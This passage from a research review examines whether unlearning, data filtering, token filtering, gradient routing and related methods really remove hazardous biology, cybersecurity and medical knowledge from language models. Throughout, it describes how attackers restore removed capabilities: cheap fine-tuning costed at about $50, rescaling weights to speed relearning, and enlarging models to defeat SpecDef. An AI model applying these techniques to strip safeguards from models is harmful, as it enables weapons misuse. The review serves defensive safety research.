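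This happens because related texts share their dominant components, so training on one hazardous fact pushes those components back toward their old values for other facts too. The minor components differ from text to text, so the pushes on them from different examples tend to cancel out.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average signal's direction and the leading components before it calculates the unlearning loss, so training has to change what is left. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which retrains the model on 80% of the facts and tests it on the other 20%. They also combined it with CIR, a 2025 method that removes common directions from each weight update. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts before and after retraining.

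| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With both additions, the model still scored close to chance after retraining, and its MMLU score fell by at most a little over one point. This is a large improvement over the methods of 2024. Most of the gain came from CIR, and MCU achieved little on its own. On the cybersecurity questions, CIR did even better when combined with an older technique called sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that small changes don't disturb. With that combination, the model scored only 28.5% after retraining.

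It is too early to call this deletion. Xiao and colleagues used 144 biology questions and 203 cybersecurity questions, so each test set had only about 30 or 40, too few for differences of a few points to mean much. Their retraining was long, with 100 passes over the WMDP questions, but they don't mention searching over learning rates. This matters because, by their own formula, more training reverses more of the change, and a higher learning rate has much the same effect as more steps. The comparison by Rosati and colleagues, published three months earlier, doesn't include MCU or CIR.

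Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's internal signals. With CIR and MCU, the unlearned model's score rose only to 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. Someone with the original model would have no need to attack the unlearned one, but the result makes it less likely that the method succeeded only because the other attack was weak. They haven't tested MCU against jailbreaks or quantization.

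### Facts that follow from other facts

A model might still be able to infer a fact after an unlearning method has deleted it completely. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose a developer deletes this fact, but the model still holds that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets both facts out of the model can conclude that Wyatt is probably Camila's child. To prevent this, the developer must also delete at least one of those two facts.

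Wu and colleagues call this deep unlearning. Let K be the facts the model held at first, U the facts that unlearning removed and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The notation Ω(K∖U, R) stands for the remaining facts together with everything that follows from them by the rules. A method has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

This goes further than the mutual-information definition of removal, which applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the model's knowledge.

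Wu and colleagues look for sets of deletions that block every route to a fact, with no unnecessary deletions. They then calculate two scores, recall and accuracy, which would both be 1 for a perfect method. Recall is the share of the deletions in a set that the method has made. There may be several such sets, so recall is based on the one the method covers best. If that set has ten deletions and the method makes eight of them, recall is 0.8. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model keeps.

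One study taught four models 400 family relationships, connected by 48 rules, and 300 biographical details about 100 fictitious people. It then tested how well four unlearning methods could delete a single relationship, averaging the results over 55 relationships. Gradient ascent could remove the target without much damage. Deep unlearning also requires removing facts from which the target can be inferred, and no method reached 0.8 on both recall (the share of necessary deletions made) and accuracy (the share of other facts kept). Among methods with a recall of at least 0.8, the best kept 77% of the other facts. The model therefore lost roughly 160 facts to make one hard to infer, although about ten deletions might have been enough.

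The losses were mostly of facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two larger models, more than 80% of the biographical details survived, but only about 60% of the family relationships. The models learned all these facts during fine-tuning, so if Deeb and Roger are right, the methods might do worse on knowledge from pretraining.

The family test was also easier than a real case in one respect, because Wu and colleagues had a complete list of the facts and rules. A developer who wants to delete a step in making a pathogen has no such list and would have to work out which combinations of ordinary biology facts imply that step.

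## How well does it work never to teach the model the information?

Prevention avoids the difficulties of unlearning, but the developer has to find the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents. The evidence so far suggests that prevention withstands tampering much better than unlearning does, but that the computing needed to teach the model the information later still costs little.

### Filtering the documents

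In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning the biology that WMDP tests. They had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 research papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched every training document for those terms. The search took little compute and flagged the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of the terms. The rest stayed in the training data.

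A second stage can sort the flagged documents more carefully. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labeled documents to tell papers on hazardous subjects from ordinary biology. Because this classifier processed only what the keyword search flagged, it needed just 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. The complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

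The "strong" version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document the keywords flag. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage of training, which used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist text. The "weak" version filters the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96% of documents. The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the keywords had flagged in that stage. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the approach discards many benign documents.

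O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on each filtered dataset, repeating some text so that every model processed 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests outside biology. They scored at chance on WMDP questions asked without a list of options. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking, the unlearning method that redirects a model's internal signals, lowered those scores slightly further.

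### Retraining the filtered models

The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on WMDP's biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues judged them more than ten times as resistant as models protected after training.

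The models also did not show the knowledge after the same amount of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, although this fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

The size of the advantage is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues used only one learning rate for these attacks. Rosati and colleagues later tried several and broke ten defenses, including a model trained on filtered data. The filter also had an unusually clear target, because its keywords came from the same papers as the attack data. A developer worried about real weapons would have to decide what counts as hazardous before searching for it.

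Other filters have removed less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. On a test of harmful capabilities, this cut the model's advantage over random guessing by 33%, leaving about two thirds of it. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on niche scientific topics, and OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

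Filtering also does little to prevent general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small share of its training documents, but can be abusive without any precise knowledge. Abusive text requires only ordinary words, which the model learns from documents throughout the training data.

### Leaving viruses out of protein models

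In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere published a less encouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) instead of words. During training, the model has to predict hidden amino acids in a protein. Such models can help researchers predict what a mutation does to a protein, but they might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

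Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. A collaboration that included the AI company Scale found that harmful knowledge may remain in Evo 2's internal layers despite the filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. Nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it was unclear how much the filter had achieved.

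Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained matching pairs of models. They used the existing ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. Looser filters removed only proteins from certain groups of viruses, such as those that infect humans.

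The filters worked selectively, and their effect grew with model size. One test scored models by how well their predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both models gained about 0.23. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found the same trend in language models. Larger models learn more from specialist text, so filtering it out has a larger effect on them.

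However, the results behind this average varied widely between viruses. Most of the largest model's drop in performance came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Its predictions about the influenza family hardly changed. In general, the filter reduced performance most where the unfiltered model had performed well.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered models. Restoring their ability to predict hidden amino acids took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for models with 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 for those with 650 million, and 14 to 24 for those with 3 billion. The largest model's fine-tuning would take 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the predictions about mutations took less computing, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the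 largest model.

Even training on permitted data restored some of the filtered ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training. *Deep Ignorance* found no such gain from training on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia is much less closely related to pathogens than non-viral proteins are to viral ones. A filtered model may therefore keep its protection after unrelated fine-tuning but lose part of it when a customer trains the model on a related subject.

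### How 10,000 steps can cost $50

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The safeguard can resist 10,000 steps and still be this cheap to reverse, because each step is cheap.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations needed to train a model as

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For the attack in *Deep Ignorance*,

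C ≈ 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹,

or about 13 exaFLOPs. Training the model in the first place took 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, for their attacks. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four runs, so that one run that updates all the weights needs close to 10 hours on one chip. At $5 an hour, that is about $50. The rule of thumb gives a similar figure, and even if each run had taken the full 17 hours on both chips, it would have cost only $170.

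At $50 for 10,000 steps, 100 steps cost 50 cents. Making a safeguard last 10,000 steps instead of 100 is real technical progress, but it adds only $49.50 to the attacker's bill. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. They add that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands.

O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the most it takes to restore the lost performance. If a model needed more steps than that to recover fully, reversing the safeguard would cost more than $50, but even 20,000 steps would cost only about $100.

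The estimate leaves out the cost of the training data, which could be much larger. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information, so truly dangerous data might be harder to collect. Nobody seems to have measured how good the data has to be. A novice who needs the model's help may also not know which papers to include.

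For proteins, the data is easy to get because most of the relevant viral sequences are public. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that the models needed data from a virus family to predict it well, and that data from other families mostly couldn't make up for its absence. Restricting access to sequences from the most dangerous viruses could therefore make relearning harder, at least for sequences that aren't already widely available.

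### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise. A news report about a refugee camp may contain two sentences on how a parasite spreads, and the developer has to either keep those sentences or discard the entire report. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

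Their alternative is to filter individual tokens. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and wanted to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge, including biology. They tried two versions:

- With loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context, but the training program doesn't adjust the weights to predict them.
- With removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never receives it.

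To do either, the developer needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine in one of Google's open models. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then added neighboring tokens that activated at least one. This labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, not just the word "catheter". Running a model with nine billion weights over all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they used these labels to train a much smaller classifier.

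They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much the filter slowed the learning of medicine:

slowdown = (computing used by the filtered model) / (computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text).

For the largest models, removing tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology but not measurably worse in more distant subjects.

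Models trained with token filtering could still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, although the model only has to recognize that a subject is unfamiliar in order to refuse.

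The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine the model learns from text that contains hardly any. An attacker would use medical text, so the figure doesn't mean that relearning takes 7,000 times as much work. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the token-removal model needed about 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. The loss-masking model needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtering model needed one and a half times as many.

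### Weights that a developer can cut out

Filtering requires labeled data, and a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to some customers but not others has to train a second model. Gradient routing addresses both problems by having the model learn the subject in a separate part of its weights, which the developer can then remove. This is closer to deletion than to prevention, but the developer prepares for the deletion during training.

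A training program normally calculates a gradient for each batch of text and uses it to adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that multiply parts of the gradient by zero, depending on the text. For a virology paper, for example, the mask can block changes to all but a chosen region of the network. Over many papers, the model's knowledge of virology should collect in that region.

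*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests an improved version of the method on a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. It balanced losing biology against keeping other knowledge better than two data filters did, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also did better when some labels were wrong. Even unlabeled biology articles mostly changed the weights set aside for biology, apparently because those weights are the easiest to adjust for new biology text once they have begun to specialize.

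Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each subject its own small module. Their method, GRAM, adds these modules to the MLP blocks, where models seem to store many facts. The output of such a block becomes

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in).

E₁ is the core, which is always on, and the other E's are the modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the program trains on virology, it turns on the core and the virology module. It always adjusts the module, but in the main experiment it adjusted the core for only half of the virology batches. Letting the core learn from some of these batches makes the model better at virology but makes the separation less complete.

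In that experiment, a model with 800 million weights learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language in four modules, one for each subject. One training run produced the equivalent of five models, one with every module off and four with a single module on. Producing them by filtering the training data would have taken five runs. GRAM closely matched the filtered models in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost. A simpler approach, which trained a core model on filtered data and then added a small set of weights for each subject, also matched them closely. However, the added sets interfered with one another when several were on at once.

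GRAM had a clearer advantage over filtering when half of the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues scored each model by how much of its training the ordinary model had needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score means that less of an unwanted subject is left. In this test, GRAM scored 0.60 on the unwanted subjects and filtering scored 0.85. A model can predict much of a cybersecurity paper from its general knowledge of English and of how papers read, which may help explain why even GRAM's score is fairly high.

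To test for hidden knowledge, they fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, and much better than an unlearning method whose effect mostly disappeared. Across models of up to five billion weights, the same amount of fine-tuning restored less of the missing capability in larger models. Roland and colleagues say that this amount represents a limited attacker, and that more data would probably bring back part of the capability. They also haven't tested whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would blur the separation.

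The provider of a closed model could use the modules for trusted access, turning on the virology module only for approved laboratories. A developer releasing open weights would have to remove the modules first, because users could turn any remaining ones back on.

### Training against the subject

O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding documents with false biology to the training data. This mostly failed, and often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores, perhaps because even false documents made the models more familiar with the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success by training directly against the documents that a filter removes.

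They also used medicine as the subject. A classifier ranked the training documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones until they had taken out 20% of the tokens. Most of the training then ran as usual on the remaining text. But after every 50 steps, the program took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which made their text less probable. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

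ordinary step: θ → θ − η · ∇L(remaining text),

suppression step: θ → θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text),

where θ is the weights, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The constant c makes the suppression steps larger. It was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

Gradient ascent after training tends to damage a model's general abilities. When it is done during pretraining, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps can repair such damage, and general performance fell only slightly. Performance on biology fell more, though much less than performance on medicine.

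Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before its loss on such papers fell to that of an unfiltered model. Among models with about a billion weights, the document-filtered one took 0.10 million tokens, the token-filtered one 0.23 million, and the one trained with DETER 2.09 million. DETER models took 3 times as many tokens as document-filtered ones at the smallest size, 113 million weights, and 20 times as many at the largest.

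This is a large relative gain, but as Glarou and Jaggi point out, the absolute numbers are small. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of what the model had processed in pretraining. The 0.10 million tokens are roughly 75,000 words, the length of a short novel, which is too little to cover much of medicine. A model that catches up after so little text has probably learned mainly how medical papers are written. The test therefore measures how quickly a model adapts to the subject more than how soon it could answer a doctor's questions. By the end of the attack, the DETER model still scored below the document-filtered model on medical exam questions, but no longer below the token-filtered one.

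DETER may also leave traces that filtering doesn't. Gradient ascent can make a correct answer less probable than plausible wrong ones, and that unusually low probability could reveal which answer is correct. Glarou and Jaggi measured how hard their models were to retrain, but didn't test whether anyone could extract facts this way.

### The costs side by side

The table compares what it takes to retrain each kind of model. The two largest prices come from Maiwald and colleagues. The rest are calculated from the reported numbers of tokens, using the rule of thumb above and Maiwald and colleagues' price for an H100. None of the prices includes the cost of collecting the data.

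| Method | Source | Weights and subject | Data for retraining | Computing (exaFLOPs) | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, biology | 305 million tokens | About 13 | About $50 |
| Document filtering | Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |
| Document filtering | Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0006 | Less than 1 cent |
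| Token filtering | Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, medicine | 0.23 million tokens | 0.0014 | Less than 1 cent |
| DETER | Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, medicine | 2.09 million tokens | 0.013 | About 4 cents |
| GRAM | Roland and colleagues | 5 billion, several subjects | 0.5 million tokens per subject, too few for full relearning | 0.015 | About 5 cents |

Only the three rows on medicine can be compared with one another, because they share a model size, subject and endpoint. The table therefore doesn't show that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a thousand times as strong as DETER. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models could answer biology questions, which requires facts, while Glarou and Jaggi stopped once the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Nobody has yet tested DETER or GRAM against an attack of 305 million tokens.

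All of these models are small compared with the leading open-weight models of 2026, some of which have more than a trillion weights. In the protein study, the cost of retraining grew at least roughly in proportion to model size. If it stayed proportional, restoring a trillion-weight model would cost $16,000 to $26,000 in computing. This is a crude extrapolation, and it would be too high for the many large models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. That cost would deter some individuals but hardly an organized group, and one person who paid it could share the retrained model with everyone else.

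## Does absent information make a model hard to retrain?

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues argued that what a model holds and how fast it learns are separate properties, so even a proof that the information is gone can't guarantee that retraining will take long. Their argument challenges the natural expectation that a model with no hazardous knowledge will be slow to acquire it. In a University of Oxford announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, for example, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

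### Same answers, different learning speed

Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would improve the output. The speed of learning therefore depends on how sensitive the output is to the weights, and the model's answers don't show this sensitivity.

Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights in a row, a and b. In one version both weights are 1. In another, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both versions multiply by 1, so nobody could tell them apart by asking questions. Someone now trains each version to multiply by 2, using the loss ½(ab − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.001:

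- In the first version, both weights rise to 1.001, and their product rises to about 1.002.
- In the second version, a rises only to 10.0001, but b rises from 0.1 to 0.11, and the product rises to about 1.1.

One step moved the second version 50 times as far as the first. Yet the two versions hold the same information, because anyone who has one pair of weights can calculate the other. A guarantee based only on information must therefore set the same minimum number of steps for both, and that minimum can't be higher than the number the faster version needs.

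Rosati and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in BERT-Tiny, a small Google language model. They trained it to sort news articles into categories, then used an unlearning method to push its accuracy on two of the categories close to chance. In one run, the model took 280 steps to relearn them. A copy with rescaled weights, which gave the same outputs, took 25. This was a single comparison on a very small model, so the size of the speed-up may not carry over to other models.

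Glarou and Jaggi found a similar mismatch between apparent ignorance and learning speed while developing DETER, their method of suppressing a subject during pretraining. They compared two ways of keeping the running averages that a training program uses to compute its steps. In models with 113 million weights, the first way raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 and the second by only 0.47, so the first model seemed far more ignorant of medicine. But the two models were about equally hard to retrain, taking 1.62 and 1.66 times as many tokens as a model trained on filtered documents. Nearly all of the first model's extra loss disappeared within a few steps of retraining.

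### A trace that shrinks but stays complete

A model can hold a piece of information in full and still learn no faster than one that never had it. Rosati and colleagues prove this with a model that has a single weight, θ, and always outputs θ. One harmful training example has label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The other examples are harmless and have label 0. The loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)².

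Let θ start at 0 and the learning rate be 0.5, so that each step moves θ halfway to the current label. If the harmful example comes first and Y is +1, θ rises to 0.5. Ten harmless examples then halve it ten times. In general, after n harmless examples,

θ = Y · η · (1 − η)ⁿ,

where η is the learning rate. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0005.

After the harmless training, the model's loss on the harmful example is 0.4995, almost the same as the 0.5 of a model that never trained on it. But the sign of θ still gives the label with certainty, because θ would be −0.0005 if Y had been −1. The weight therefore carries one full bit of information about Y, as it did before the harmless training.

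Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful example until the output is within 0.1 of Y. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error.

| Place of the harmful example | Size of the weight after training | Information about Y | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of eleven | 0.5 | 1 bit | 16 |
| First of eleven | 0.0005 | 1 bit | 22 |
| Left out | 0 | None | 22 |

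Moving the harmful example from last to first slows relearning without removing any information. Relearning is no slower than this when the example is left out, even though that removes all the information. An attacker who knew to look at the sign wouldn't need to retrain the model, so slow retraining doesn't protect information that someone can extract another way.

The example is much simpler than a language model, and the order of training matters in it only because it changes where the attacker starts. Rosati and colleagues also tested the effect of order on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They inserted the same block of training on a target task at different points in a longer run on ordinary text, then measured how quickly the finished model relearned the task. Relearning tended to be faster when the block came later, though the effect was small on one of the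 two tasks. They didn't measure how much information remained in these models.

### No information, but one step away

A model can also be easy to retrain when the information is absent. Suppose the input X is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is X. The model outputs a · X, and its weight a is 0, so it always outputs 0. Neither its output nor its weight carries any information about the right answers. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step at a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model then gives the right answer for both inputs.

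The model learns this quickly because the input already contains everything it needs, and only the connection to the output is missing. A language model trained without virology is in a somewhat similar position. It still has general biology knowledge and can interpret scientific papers, and both should help it learn virology.

Absent information doesn't always mean fast relearning either. If the model outputs a · b · X, it holds no information when a is 0 and b is 1, and again when both are 0. In the first case one step is enough. In the second the weights never move, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. (An attacker could get them moving by nudging one of them away from 0.)

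Rosati and colleagues built a larger version of this on Pythia-160M. They set one trainable part to zero, so the model gave the same output for every news article. Retraining that part brought accuracy on the news categories to 70% after a median of one step. When they shrank the signals entering it to 2% of their normal size, retraining took 306 steps. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2,500 would exactly cancel this apparent resistance.

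An attacker still has to supply the information the developer removed, even if the model relearns it quickly. In the one-step case, the training example supplied it. One example is enough to teach a rule such as "the answer equals the input", but a model has to learn independent facts one by one. Removal may therefore be harder to reverse when the dangerous information consists of many arbitrary details that are hard to find.

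### Retesting *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues then took two models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. In that paper, filtering had seemed to make the hazardous biology much harder to relearn. They made a second version of each model by rescaling some of its weights so that the changes cancelled out, which took no training or data. The new versions behaved exactly like the originals apart from rounding.

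All four versions then trained on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, four at a time, for 293 steps. Another 100 questions were used for testing. The table gives averages over three runs that differed only in the order of the questions. The last column is the median number of steps before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Steps to 60% |
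|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The sped-up filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. The slowed-down unfiltered model did worse than the original filtered one on the test questions and took longer to reach 60%, even though it had trained on everything the filter removes. So slow relearning isn't good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

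Rosati and colleagues' data doesn't establish their stronger claim, that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the models happen to represent what they compute. They sped up only the filtered model. A fair test of filtering would compare both models at their fastest, and the unfiltered one might then have pulled ahead again. The close match was also on questions the models had just been trained on. On the test questions, the sped-up filtered model was still six points behind, though with only 100 questions a gap of that size could easily be chance.

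The attack was also far shorter than the original one and used quiz questions instead of research papers. It ran plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, whereas people usually fine-tune language models with optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight and may respond differently to rescaling. The paper is a preprint, and nobody seems to have repeated the test yet.

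Even without rescaling, the attacker's choice of learning rate affects how quickly retraining works. When Rosati and colleagues retrained the filtered model in February 2026 at a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached only 47.6% on WMDP biology after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it passed 60% after about 126 steps.

No one on the *Deep Ignorance* team appears to have replied to the October paper. The closest thing to a reply is a LessWrong post by the team's lead author, O'Brien (2026), who worries that his work painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He maintains that it prevents learning but calls it insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. In 2025 he had played down fine-tuning because models then gave little obvious help to attackers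 who already had the relevant data. He now regards that as a failure to think ahead. He doesn't mention rescaling in the post, so he takes no position there on the claim that the original measurements were an artifact.

### Making a model slow on purpose

If learning speed is separate from information, a developer could try to control it directly. Rosati and colleagues call this convergence-rate control, and their SpecDef defense is an example. They considered three methods. The first is to place the model in a dead end that training can't escape, but such dead ends are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The second is to move the weights far from where an attacker wants them, but this doesn't work well because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks. The remaining option is to make the loss more sharply curved.

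Let L measure how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. If L is large, a big step overshoots, so training has to use small ones. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, the best methods that use only slopes need up to about

√(2 · L · d² / ε)

steps, where d is the distance to the solution and ε is the remaining loss the attacker will accept. Making L 100 times as large makes this limit 10 times as high. Real models also have a floor. Many language models stop learning at learning rates below about one in a million, because the changes to the weights become too small to have any effect. SpecDef aims to curve the loss so sharply that any learning rate above this floor wrecks the model. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes less than 15 seconds.

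An attacker can undo this by spreading the curvature over more layers. If the defender has raised the relevant quantity to M, using k times as many layers brings it down to

M^(1/k).

For M = 1,000,000, tripling the number of layers reduces it to 100. Rosati and colleagues tried this on a protected model that originally had 360 million weights. They had to make the model about four times as large to undo a multiplier of 100,000, and about ten times as large to undo one of 10 million. Thus, when the defender's multiplier was 100 times as high, the attacker needed a model only about two and a half times as large.

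They therefore treat safety, where nobody is attacking the model, separately from security. Convergence-rate control may be useful for safety, for example to keep a company from accidentally stripping a model's refusals while adapting it to a new task. At present, though, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to use an open-weight model. For security, it deters only attackers who lack skill or computing power. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing down training, but it doesn't rule out every kind of tamper resistance.

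### What a guarantee would have to cover

Rosati and colleagues define a guarantee as a minimum number of training steps, B, that holds for a stated family of attacks. If τ(A) is the number of steps that attack A needs, then

B ≤ the smallest τ(A) for any attack A in the family.

A guarantee that a model is hard to retrain is only as strong as the fastest attack it covers, and it doesn't apply to attacks it doesn't cover. The developer has to specify the attacker's data, the optimizers and learning rates allowed, the length of training, and what the attacker may do to the weights beforehand. Preparation such as rescaling weights or adding layers may involve no training steps, so a guarantee about the attacker's total effort has to count it separately. The developer should also state how much general ability the model must keep for the attack to count as a success.

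*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) reviewed 15 defenses against harmful fine-tuning and found that each assumed a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run. It then tested six of the defenses on four open-weight models at three learning rates, simply by training for longer. After three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, the model was more harmful than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model at the highest learning rate, the harmfulness scores for all six defenses ended within 0.013 of the undefended version's score.

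The exceptions were one defense that kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks that succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. These defenses mostly protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtering. But it shows why a guarantee has to specify a training budget, since an attacker who has the weights can keep training.

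Glarou and Jaggi deal with part of the optimizer problem by giving the attacker the learning rate and schedule that need the fewest tokens for each model. A full guarantee would have to go much further. It might state, for example, that nobody with 300 million tokens of published biology papers and $10,000 of computing could raise a model's score on a certain test above 40% without ruining its other abilities, whatever optimizer they used and however they altered the weights first. Nobody appears to have proved anything like this for a large language model. Experiments can't fully replace a proof, because a better attack might work where the tested ones failed. Even a successful attack only sets an upper limit on the data and computing needed for retraining.

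## When does personal information have to be deleted?

Deleting a private fact, such as a stranger's home address, keeps attackers from extracting it from the model, whereas anyone who gets the weights could recover a fact that was only suppressed. Retraining is much less of a threat to deleted private facts than to deleted science, because an attacker can train the model on published virology papers but doesn't have the stranger's address to train on. European law may also require deletion, although regulators disagree about whether a model stores personal data.

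### How researchers detect memorization

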